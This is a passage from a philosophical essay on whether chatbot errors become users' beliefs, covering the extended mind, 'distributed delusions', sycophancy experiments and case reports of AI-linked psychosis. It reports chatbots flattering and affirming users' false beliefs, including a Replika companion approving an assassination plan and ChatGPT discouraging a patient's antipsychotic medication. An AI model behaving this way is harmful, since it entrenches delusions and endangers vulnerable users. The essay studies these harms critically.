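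The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished between a standing belief and a mere disposition to believe. Anyone who can multiply is disposed to believe that 17 times 6 is 102, and will believe it after a moment's work, but most people haven't believed it all along. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* explains that we can describe a disposition by saying that if a certain condition holds, the thing will enter a certain state, or is likely to. Both Inga and the person multiplying fit such a description, since each will give the right answer if asked. But the question reminds Inga of something she already believed, while the other person forms a new belief.

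By this distinction, the woman is disposed to believe any answer the chatbot gives her. If it is about to give her the wrong street, she is about to acquire a false belief but doesn't have one yet.

A defender of the extended mind could reply that people believe many things they have never stored. In the Stanford encyclopedia's example, someone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Some philosophers explain this by saying we implicitly believe whatever we can swiftly derive from our explicit beliefs. A chatbot is swift, but it derives the museum's address from its parameters, not from anything the woman believes. To count the address as one of her implicit beliefs, we would first have to credit her with believing everything else the parameters encode.

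The encyclopedia's example of a chess program helps the defender more. The program almost always tries to bring its queen out early, although it contains no statement of that rule. The tendency comes from many other features of the program working together. Few philosophers would say that the program literally believes it should get its queen out early, but a person might have a belief in a similar way, as a stable pattern with no stored sentence behind it. If a model answered "53rd Street" however the question was worded and whoever asked it, a user could rely on that answer about as safely as Otto relies on his notebook entry. Whether the answer stays the same therefore matters more than whether it is stored as a sentence.

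### Nine answers in ten

Suppose a model answers "53rd Street" 90% of the time and "51st Street" the other 10%, and each answer is independent of the ones before. The woman always asks before she goes to the museum and never doubts the answer. What does she believe about the address before she asks?

The woman might believe that the museum is on 53rd Street, since that is the chatbot's usual answer. The occasional "51st Street" would then be like a slip Inga makes when she is tired, even though she knows the address. This is the most natural description for someone who wants to treat the chatbot as memory. But Inga can catch her slip if 51st Street sounds wrong to her as she says it, while the woman has only the chatbot's answer in front of her.

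The figure of 90 per cent is how often the model answers 53rd Street, not how confident the woman is in that answer. Philosophers often measure confidence by what a person would bet. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that the museum is on 53rd Street would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. But once the woman has an answer, she accepts it completely, and would pay almost a dollar for a ticket on whichever street she had just read. High confidence may also not be enough for belief. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery can be 99.99 per cent confident of losing and still regard the result as an open question.

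Beliefs also have to stay the same while a person makes plans. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as "fixed points in deliberation". Suppose the woman asks for the address once when she books a restaurant near the museum and again when she sets out. The probability that the two answers agree is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so nearly one time in five she will book by one address and walk to another. If she asks ten times, the chance that she gets "51st Street" at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Otto's entry stays the same each time he reads it.

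She is best described as having no belief about the street until she asks, only a disposition to form one. This would be less clear if the model gave the usual answer 999 times in a thousand. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* allows for "in-between" cases, in which it isn't quite right to say either that someone has a belief or that they lack it, and hers might then be one of them. But even on the description most favourable to the extended mind, she believes only the model's usual answer in advance, not the unusual one. A sporadic error, like the three different birthdays Kalai and colleagues obtained for one person, therefore can't be a false belief the user already has. An error the model repeats every time is a better candidate, and one the tool has written down is better still.

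### Whether the user must have accepted the error

The condition of past endorsement would exclude the tetanus note, because the man never accepted that he had the injection in 2021. More generally, it would mean that an AI tool's mistake can't be the user's belief until the user has consciously accepted it.

Read strictly, though, the condition might also exclude Twin Otto. Clark and Chalmers don't explain why he wrote "51st Street". If he misheard the address, he accepted the wrong street before he wrote it down, so he meets the condition. If he heard "53rd Street" correctly but wrote it down wrong, he never accepted 51st Street, so under the condition he would not have the belief that Clark and Chalmers say he has.

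Memory raises the same difficulty. Suppose Inga's memories of two trips to New York have gradually merged, so that she would now say "51st Street" if asked. She has never consciously accepted that address, yet it seems natural to say she has had it wrong for some time. If we require past endorsement for the man's notes but not for Inga's memories, we are treating them differently because the notes are outside his head, which is the prejudice the parity principle was meant to remove.

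But dropping the condition also creates a problem. An enemy who altered Otto's notebook overnight would change what Otto believed. A company that edited its users' saved notes could change the beliefs of thousands of people while they slept, without persuading them of anything. Clark and Chalmers's comparison with brain surgery makes this a little easier to accept, since a surgeon could presumably give Inga a false belief in her sleep. It is harder to accept when the user has never read any version of the record, because then little connects him to it except his readiness to believe it. If that readiness were enough, Otto would seem to have a belief about every number in the telephone directory.

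A compromise would require the user to have accepted how the tool makes its records, but not each record. The man asked his assistant to file his clinic letters, and he relies on the results, much as he trusts his eyesight without consciously approving each thing he sees. On this version, the misread date is one of his false beliefs, but a date inserted by a hacker is not. Twin Otto's slip of the pen also counts as a false belief, because he made it while following a practice he had long relied on. The compromise gives less protection to someone who has told an assistant to record whatever seems useful, since that person has accepted almost any record in advance.

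### Cloud-Otto and LLM-Otto

The philosopher Robert Clowes updated the notebook story with a character called Cloud-Otto, whom Osler also discusses. Cloud-Otto has an app that keeps a list of his favourite places in New York. When the company upgrades the app, his free subscription starts giving him the city's ten most popular places instead. He doesn't notice, and goes wherever the app sends him.

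If regular use, easy access and automatic endorsement are enough for belief, Cloud-Otto now falsely believes that these ten places are his favourites. Nobody entered anything false, and the list may be accurate as a list of popular places, but he takes it to be a list of his favourites. The compromise about past endorsement implies instead that the new list isn't part of what he believes until he reads it and takes it for his own, because he accepted a list he had made himself and the company has replaced it with one made in another way.

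Unlike a false belief about an address, a false belief about one's own favourites can also become true if one acts on it. If Cloud-Otto visits the popular places for long enough, he may come to like them best. Osler warns that digital tools can blur the line between storing important parts of ourselves and changing who we take ourselves to be.

Her own character, LLM-Otto, relies on a chatbot that uses records of their past conversations to remind him of his favourite spots. One day its list includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and he searches Manhattan for a place he thinks he remembers. Osler adds that the chatbot might show him a generated photograph of himself at the museum, which could give him something like a memory of being there. She also imagines the company putting the record of past conversations behind a paywall, after which the chatbot gives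 generic recommendations. She argues that in each case the chatbot not only gives LLM-Otto a false belief but also takes part in his remembering and distorts it, so that the false memory is spread across the two of them.

Osler's argument is about the process of remembering, and it is less convincing as an account of what LLM-Otto believed before he asked the chatbot. The Yankee Museum was neither in his head nor in the saved conversations, so he had no standing belief in it to retrieve. The model invented it while composing the list. If the chatbot is part of how he remembers, then his recall went wrong, much as Inga's would if she combined two trips while trying to think of an address.

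Suppose LLM-Otto replies that he would love to go back to the Yankee Museum, the software saves this as one of his preferences, and by the next day he has forgotten the conversation. The saved entry about the invented museum now meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions: he uses the store regularly, can reach it easily, trusts it, and the entry is there because he once accepted what it says. The past-endorsement condition therefore excludes something a tool made up only until the user first believes it. After that, it qualifies as a belief on the same terms as anything else he has learned.

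### Beliefs that only the AI could understand

LLM-Otto at least understands what a museum is. In *Making AI Intelligible*, a book about what the outputs of AI systems mean, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider whether people could also acquire concepts from AI. They argue that AI systems can have concepts, and that if such a system is part of someone's mind, that person inherits its concepts. They add that the concepts available to a creature depend partly on what it can perceive and do, so a person who has become partly artificial may be able to think things they could not think before.

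This could make it unclear whether a tool has made an error at all. Elsewhere in the book, Cappelen and Dever discuss a program trained to recognise stop signs in photographs. They suggest that it really detects an enormously complicated structural property of the images, S, which almost certainly no human mind could grasp. They also mention research in which small changes to a picture, such as a few bits of coloured tape on the object, cause such programs to misclassify it. Suppose such a change makes the program report a stop sign where there is none. The report is false if it means that there is a stop sign, but it may well be true if it means that the image has S. A driver who had inherited the program's concept might then have a true belief about S and a false belief about the road.

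But it is hard to see how S could be part of anything the driver believes. She can't infer anything from S or notice that it conflicts with her beliefs. She brakes because she thinks there is a stop sign.

Cappelen and Dever could appeal to deference. On Burge's view, a man can have beliefs about arthritis even though he misunderstands it, because doctors determine what the word means, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that AI systems could take over this role from experts. But the man understands quite a lot about arthritis, whereas the driver knows only that S is whatever the program detects. She can believe that an image has whatever property the program detects, but this is a belief about the program, and she fully understands what she believes.

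Extending the mind to include an expert could also remove an error. Clark and Chalmers say in a footnote that if the man always deferred to his doctor about his illness, his extended belief might be that he has some other disease in his thigh, which is true. A user who misremembers an address but always follows an accurate assistant could be in the same position.

### Reading, accepting and remembering

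On the embedded view, Twin Otto acquires the same false belief again each time he opens his notebook, so his beliefs come and go in a way that Clark and Chalmers find unnatural. The view is much more natural for people with ordinary memories, who can read a tool's mistake once, accept it and remember it, as they would something from a newspaper.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, give a more detailed account of how a belief passes from an AI system to a person. They define belief offloading as using outside resources, deliberately or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. For an interaction with AI to count, they set three conditions:

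1. Uptake: the person comes to believe something at least partly because of how the AI presented or recommended it.
2. Formation: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. Integration: the belief lasts beyond the interaction and goes on guiding the person in other situations.

Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot which grocery store to use. It suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. The newcomer shops there for months and gradually becomes, in other people's eyes and their own, a Waitrose sort of person, although their own values might have led them to the cheaper ALDI. Another user asks for a nearby shop with good prices and quality. The chatbot mentions that Waitrose is closest but more expensive, and the user decides on ALDI. This user handed over the search but kept the decision. Guingrich and colleagues similarly distinguish offloading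 a belief from delegating an inquiry while keeping the final say.

Guingrich and colleagues present belief offloading as part of the tradition that Clark and Chalmers began, but it doesn't fit there easily. The uptake condition for offloading excludes beliefs that a person merely retrieves from an outside system, as Otto does with his notebook. Guingrich and colleagues also describe offloading as moving parts of a belief into the external system, while their integration condition requires the opposite, that the person has "internalized" the belief. If the newcomer would keep shopping at Waitrose even if the chatbot disappeared, the belief is no longer in the chatbot. They also mention people who maintain a belief because an AI system keeps affirming it. Someone who would give up the belief as soon as the affirmations stopped is a much better example of a belief that depends on something outside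 the person.

### Correcting the record

A false belief that comes from a tool can be extended or internalised. An extended false belief consists partly of the tool's record and would change if someone corrected the record. An internalised false belief is now held in the user's own memory. We can test which kind a person has by correcting the record without telling them, leaving them the tool as usual, and seeing what they do when the matter next comes up.

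If someone changes "51st" to "53rd" in Twin Otto's notebook tonight, he will walk to the right street tomorrow. If someone corrects the tetanus note to 2012, the man will give the nurse the right date. But if the developer changes the chatbot so that it recommends ALDI, the newcomer, who stopped asking it long ago, will still go to Waitrose. Correcting a record changes an extended belief because the record is part of that belief. The chatbot's answer only caused the newcomer's internalised belief, so changing the chatbot now leaves the belief in place.

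Defenders of the extended and embedded views both predict that Twin Otto will open the notebook, read "53rd Street" and believe it. They disagree only about whether he already had a false belief during the night before the correction, so the test doesn't show that the extended mind thesis is true. Even on the embedded view, though, the test distinguishes between errors the user already remembers and errors the user would pick up afresh from the tool.

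Many users will have the same error in both the tool and their own memory. Suppose the man has read the tetanus note a dozen times and remembers the year 2021. After the note is corrected, he looks it up and finds 2012. If he accepts the new date without hesitation, his belief still depended on the note rather than on his memory. If he insists that it was 2021, he has internalised the error, and he might even change the note back.

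An internalised error can be short-lived. Once the woman has read "51st Street" and put her phone away, correcting the chatbot won't change her route unless she asks again. She carries the mistake in her own head during the walk, and may have forgotten it by the evening.

Beliefs that follow from the error are harder to correct. Guingrich and colleagues use a psychological model in which beliefs form a network, and changing one can affect others in proportion to how closely they are connected. They describe a person who relies on an AI system to decide which news sources are reliable and then believes what those sources report. Correcting the system's list of sources would leave all those later beliefs in place. The same can happen when the original error is in a record. Suppose that, before anyone corrects the tetanus note, the man reads "2021" to the nurse and she tells him he doesn't need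 a booster. He forgets the date but remembers her advice. Someone then changes the note to 2012, but he has no reason to look at it again because he thinks the nurse has settled the matter.

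## False beliefs built up in conversation

The wrong tetanus date and the wrong street began as mistakes in a tool, but in conversation the user can supply the mistake. Osler gives the example of someone who asks Claude how to retrieve a huge inheritance that they say their mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts this "difficult family situation" as real and suggests talking to the mother, researching Swiss law or hiring a lawyer. Its remarks about Swiss law may all be true, but if the inheritance doesn't exist, Claude has still added a plan and a good deal of detail to what may have been a vague suspicion.

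### Distributed delusions

Osler uses the term "distributed delusion" for a false belief, memory or story about oneself that spans a person and an AI system. It develops through their exchanges, so neither of them simply passes it to the other. Her paper, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, starts from distributed cognition, a family of theories that treat thinking as spread across people and the things they use. She thinks the spread is a matter of degree, along dimensions like Heersmink's.

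She describes two ways this can happen. The AI system can introduce an error into a process it shares with the user, as when LLM-Otto's chatbot invents a museum while helping him remember his favourite places. Or the user can introduce the error, and the chatbot can affirm it and build on it.

In some conversations, the chatbot makes errors of its own and also builds on what the user says. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with confusion, delusions of grandeur and total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had given her false information about how a romantic interest felt about her, which was the software's own error. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. It is hard to say whose error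 this was, because the chatbot suggested the conclusion but she had raised the subject. She also had a fever, and the messages alone can't show what made her ill.

### An instrument and a companion

Osler thinks chatbots are unusually good at sustaining false beliefs because they serve two functions. A chatbot is a cognitive artefact, like a notebook, that people use to store plans and work through ideas. It is also a "quasi-Other", which users address as "you" and experience as a companion, even if they know it isn't a person.

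The companion's agreement matters because people rely on one another to check what is real. When Osler hears a ringing, she asks her partner whether they hear it too, in case it is her tinnitus. People also check their interpretations, for instance by asking a friend whether they see an argument at work the same way. A chatbot can't hear the ringing and wasn't at the argument, but its agreement can still make a belief feel shared. Its answers seem authoritative because they draw on a vast amount of human writing. The user can also reread the transcript as if it were proof that somebody else agreed.

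Cults and conspiracy communities can also sustain a delusion, but people have to seek them out. Longreads' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis* (2026) quotes an interview in which Osler says she doesn't carry a cult "tailored to agree with me" in her pocket, but she does carry Claude.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty and received a sentence of nine years' custody, beginning in hospital. The fullest public account is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

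Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for police and military jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, until 2 December. He created a companion called Sarai, and within days he had told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and Sarai replied that it didn't think so. On 22 December he asked about going after his target early, and Sarai told him this would be all right.

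Other replies had the opposite effect. When Chail said he would probably die, Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and surrendered because of it, and Hilliard accepted that account. Osler mentions that Sarai did not want him to die, but not that this reply helped end the attack. She also quotes Sarai calling the plan "very wise" and Chail "very well trained", but neither of those replies appears in the judge's remarks.

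The dates show that Sarai didn't give Chail the idea of killing the Queen. It may have strengthened his resolve, but nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without the app. The psychiatrists who gave evidence before the sentencing disagreed about whether he had been psychotic (out of touch with reality), but two on opposite sides both saw a role for the app. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought he was lonely and suicidal, which made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, rejected the diagnosis of psychosis but thought the supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic, in September at the earliest, and that he had formed the plan before he became ill.

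Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement helped turn Chail's delusions into action. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler remarked that none of the patients who believed they were generals had ever tried to behave like one. But Chail had been acting on his plan for months before he downloaded Replika, so his case only weakly supports Osler's suggestion.

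The app contributed more clearly to a different belief. Chail thought he was using it to talk to an angel he would be united with after death, and he told Dr Brown that this was quite a big part of his motivation. But even this belief drew on earlier experience, since he had been hearing a female voice since childhood and believed the voice and the app were the same person.

### Whether influence is enough

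A defender of the embedded view would say that the app sent sentences to Chail and that his delusions were entirely his own. Osler grants that readers who reject distributed cognition can still accept much of her argument, because a chatbot that affirms errors can change someone's grasp of reality without being part of their mind.

Influence does seem enough to explain much of Chail's case. In February 2022, at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, he said that Sarai was the only one left of the figures he had experienced. Sarai disappeared after he began antipsychotic medication. By then the belief no longer depended on replies from the app, much as the newcomer to Cambridge would have kept shopping at Waitrose without the chatbot. The sentence that made him give himself up had also been in his own memory when he needed it.

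The idea of a distributed delusion fits the December conversations better. On 18 December Chail suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and Sarai replied that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it answered that their love was real, and he went on believing that they would be together after death. If someone keeps needing such answers to sustain a belief, the belief depends on the conversation in a way that a remembered falsehood doesn't. But a defender of the embedded view can accept that dependence too. Because Osler treats distribution as a matter of degree, it is hard to say how a slightly distributed delusion differs from one that a chatbot influenced. Her account is more useful as a reason to study the whole exchange, since a false belief can grow even when no single reply contains a false statement.

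Her use of "delusion" is also broad. In clinical use, she says, a delusion is a false belief that persists despite clear evidence against it. She extends the word to milder cases, such as someone who uses a chatbot to build a flattering but inaccurate account of a break-up. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti has independently defended a broad use. According to *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency* (2024), people who call a belief delusional are judging that it is implausible and seems central to the speaker's identity, and they do this both inside and outside the clinic.

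The broad use is defensible, but it makes it easy to treat evidence about one group as evidence about another. Most people who think too well of their conduct in a break-up are not ill and might reconsider if a friend objected. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that "AI psychosis", the popular name for the severe cases, is not a formal diagnosis. The experiments on sycophancy measure how sure ordinary people are of their opinions, not psychosis.

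### Remembering with someone who wasn't there

Osler compares conversations with chatbots to the way people remember together. When a long-married couple talk about an old holiday, one might recall the hotel and the other the rain, and together they reconstruct something neither could have alone. Each can also correct the other. But two people with the same false memory can make each other more confident of it, and one partner can deliberately distort what the other remembers.

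A wife's agreement is evidence that it rained on the holiday because she has her own memory of the weather and could have disagreed. A chatbot can join in this sort of conversation, but if it knows about the holiday only from the husband, its agreement is almost no evidence that he is right. Osler points out that better fact-checking would help with public facts, but Claude doesn't know her mother, and the details of a family quarrel may not be recorded anywhere a chatbot could look.

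A chatbot may be the better partner for checking public facts. If it can search the web, it might find the weather records for that week, and its disagreement would then be stronger evidence than the wife's.

### What agreement does to confidence

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy, but they measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some studies test whether a model agrees with false claims, while others test whether it endorses what users did in a personal conflict or supports their politics.

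Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with an example picked to fit it. The user then takes the example as a fair sample of the world.

Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and thinks a narrow rule, "even numbers that go up by two", and a broad rule, "any even numbers", are equally likely. The broad rule is correct. Ten possible sequences fit the narrow rule, and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10. The user proposes the narrow rule and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. The chance of seeing that sequence is 1 in 10 if the narrow rule is right and 1 in 100 if the broad one is, so the user's probability for the narrow rule rises from 50 per cent to about 91. A second example that fits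 the narrow rule raises it to 99. If the chatbot had chosen at random from all 100 sequences, its first example would have had a 90 per cent chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, users learn nothing from such an exchange. In the example, half the users would propose the broad rule and mostly see sequences that rule out the narrow one, but the average probability users assign to the narrow rule would still be exactly 50 per cent. Individual users, however, tend to become more certain of whatever they happened to guess.

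They tested this with 557 people, who saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In two more rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them new sequences. The true rule was that all three numbers are even.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
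| To conflict with the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Confidence differed greatly between the confirming and conflicting sequences, but the difference in how many people found the rule could be due to chance. Even with random sequences, about 70 per cent failed to find the rule, and the main benefit was that people stopped being sure of a wrong answer. Being wrong about a number puzzle that takes about five minutes is very different from having a delusion, but the result shows how someone can become more confident of a mistake without reading anything false.

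The effect also appears in matters that people care about. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

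Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and they were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Every comparison was with a critical reply, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. The experiments had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

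Their results also bear on the idea of the quasi-Other. In the imagined disputes, neither a warm, human-like tone nor the belief that a human wrote the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt. Both should have increased the effect if agreement works by making a belief feel shared. People trusted the supposedly human advice more, but it didn't sway them more. Sycophantic replies had a greater effect on those who thought the adviser was objective, which suggests that the chatbot's apparent authority matters more than its companionship.

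In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, based on three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. One-sided facts accounted for this effect, and how much people enjoyed the conversation depended on validation. Companionship may therefore do more to make people return to a chatbot than to convince them. But these brief conversations don't resemble Chail's three weeks with Sarai.

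### Patients and estimates

Doctors have only recently begun to publish cases. Longreads describes the first to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, that of a woman with no history of psychosis who was treated at the University of California, San Francisco. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues found three common themes in such delusions: a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI is sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it. Sarai, as both angel and lover, fits the last two. All three themes resemble delusions that people had long before chatbots.

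The most widely quoted figure for how common this is comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) puts this at 560,000 people a week. The estimate comes from an automated analysis, not a count of diagnoses. It also does not show that chatbots caused the symptoms, since someone who is already ill may write to a chatbot about it.

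Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a medical centre in Nashville and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or about 13 in every 100,000. The true number could well be higher, because a case appears in the records only if a clinician learned about the chatbot use and wrote it down. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication before.

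Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role. In 18 cases it had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, in 6 the AI was itself the subject of the delusion, and in only 3 it had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. One case fitted none of the categories. They found no cases of what they call "coauthor", in which a harmful story develops through repeated dialogue. This type is the closest to Osler's distributed delusions, so its absence is some evidence that they are not common. But the researchers were reading clinical notes, and they would have needed the conversations themselves to tell who had contributed which idea.

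Shah and Morrin had such a transcript. Their patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken a large dose of psilocybin with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected and had some link with AI. When he asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also suggested ways to promote his revelations and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic drug. Some of its advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan.

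The exchange looks much like co-authorship, since the man supplied the idea of an awakening and the chatbot supplied levels, slogans and a marketing plan. But Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. His care plan banned ChatGPT and he improved, but he was also sleeping again and had stopped taking the drugs, so his recovery doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed to his illness. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

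## Experiments on whether people take up AI errors

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in a case like that of Shah and Morrin's patient, because researchers can give similar groups of people different tools or no tool.

The experiments don't all measure the same thing, however. Someone can copy a tool's answer without believing it, or believe it while using the tool and forget it later. To find out whether people have kept an error, researchers have to take the tool away and ask them again, and several of the best-known experiments don't do this.

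### A word added to the list

*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the case of Otto's notebook, though it didn't involve AI. Students listened to about 20 unrelated words and typed each one into a computer file. The screen then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, they used it to write down the words they had heard and rated how confident they were that each had been on the list. After three rounds without tampering, a researcher secretly added a word to the file during the fourth.

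In the first experiment, all 72 students copied out the added word, but not all of them believed the file, since 19 gave the word a confidence of zero. Average confidence in the added word was 79 per cent when it was in the middle of the list and 46 per cent when it came first, compared with 89 per cent for the real words. The researchers then said they might have added a word and asked the students which one it was. Only 28 per cent of those with the word in the middle picked it out, compared with 53 per cent of those with the word first.

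Two further experiments, with 40 and 120 students, tested whether the added word had become part of the students' own memories. After another 30 seconds of counting, the students had to say, without the file, which words had been on the final list. In the larger experiment, they had already answered the same question with the file. The table gives the percentage of words they said had been on the list.

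| Test | Added word | Words really on the list | Words never presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 students, with the file | 78% | 98% | Not tested |
| The same students, without the file | 48% | 70% | 4% |
| 40 students, without the file | 60% | 66% | 2.5% |

About half the students therefore remembered a word they had never heard. Among those who had accepted the word while they had the file, 54 per cent still accepted it afterwards. The rest may have forgotten the word rather than realised it was wrong, because they were forgetting real words too. Of the students who had rejected the word, 26 per cent later accepted it, but this group had fewer than 30 people.

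Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, connects this study to the extended mind thesis and generative AI, and says that the volunteers were highly confident about the rogue word. Many were, but average confidence in the 40-person experiment was only 50 per cent.

Risko and colleagues suggest that people miss the change because they don't try hard to remember what they have saved, and so have little to compare the file with. Some of the support for this comes from a well-known 2011 study of memory and computers, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that parts of that study have repeatedly failed to replicate. However, Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, found that people who relied on a written list and then lost it recalled fewer of the real words and more words that had never been presented, even though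 nobody had tampered with the list. Relying on an accurate record can apparently lead to false memories once the record is gone.

In a follow-up, Pereira, Kelly and Risko found that people were less susceptible to such tampering when they thought the file was less reliable. This fits Clark's view that Otto's notebook would stop being part of his mind if he began to suspect that someone was altering it.

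The students had typed the list themselves less than a minute earlier, which should have made the change easier to notice. Someone whose AI assistant writes the notes has no memory of writing them and may not read them for months, so the man with the wrong tetanus date would find it much harder than these students to catch the error.

### Errors that outlast the tool

A word on a list is a single fact, but people who use a tool that keeps making the same kind of mistake might also learn to make that mistake themselves.

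Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people take up an AI's errors, using an invented disease. Participants looked at images of 2,500 dark and light cells and decided whether each patient was ill. Half of them learned that a majority of dark cells meant illness, and the other half learned the opposite. Some participants also saw a label, supposedly from an AI system, that said "positive" or "negative". The label was correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the 10 in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. The "AI" was a simulation that only displayed labels, so the experiments show how people treat automated advice in general rather than chatbots in particular.

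Although the task was easy without help, many people followed the AI's wrong labels, and some kept making the same mistake after the researchers told them the AI was switched off. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the procedure with a group that never had AI advice. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

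| Experiment | People given the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal | Errors by people who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 100 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 98 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, warned that AI can err | 81 | 32% | 15% | 6% |

People's errors while using the AI show that they followed it. Their errors after it was removed show that it still affected them, but it is less clear that they had formed a belief. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned the AI's rule, or may simply have been slow to start paying attention again. Images with equal numbers of dark and light cells help distinguish these explanations, because the AI had never given advice on such images and the instructions didn't say how to classify them. If people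 had only been inattentive, their answers should have been more or less random. In the second experiment, those who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the 5 images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the others. The difference is small, but it recurred in the third experiment, which makes it more likely that people had learned something from the AI.

Practising the task without the AI did not stop people from deferring to its labels. In the third experiment of 2023, 99 people misjudged only 7 per cent of the critical images when they worked alone, but 37 per cent when they then received the AI's labels.

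About 81 per cent of participants in that experiment also said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. In the first of the 2026 experiments, with 175 students, the group told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the true figure of 17 per cent. Yet this group made the most errors; people can know roughly how often a tool is wrong without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

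Warnings had mixed results. In the same experiment, students who read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13 per cent of the critical images while using it, compared with 29 per cent for those who read nothing about its accuracy. A general warning also helped in the second experiment, with 198 people. But in the third experiment, warned participants followed the AI almost as often as the others did. Once they no longer had the AI, their error rate was 15 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

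In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (December 2024), Glickman and Sharot found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. This happened with several kinds of algorithm, including a widely used text-to-image system, so the effect isn't limited to labels on pictures of cells.

### False memories after a chatbot interview

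Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a misleading question can change what a witness remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot strengthens this effect. They showed 200 people a two-and-a-half-minute silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group went straight to a memory test, while the other three first answered 25 questions, five of which assumed something false. One of the five was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

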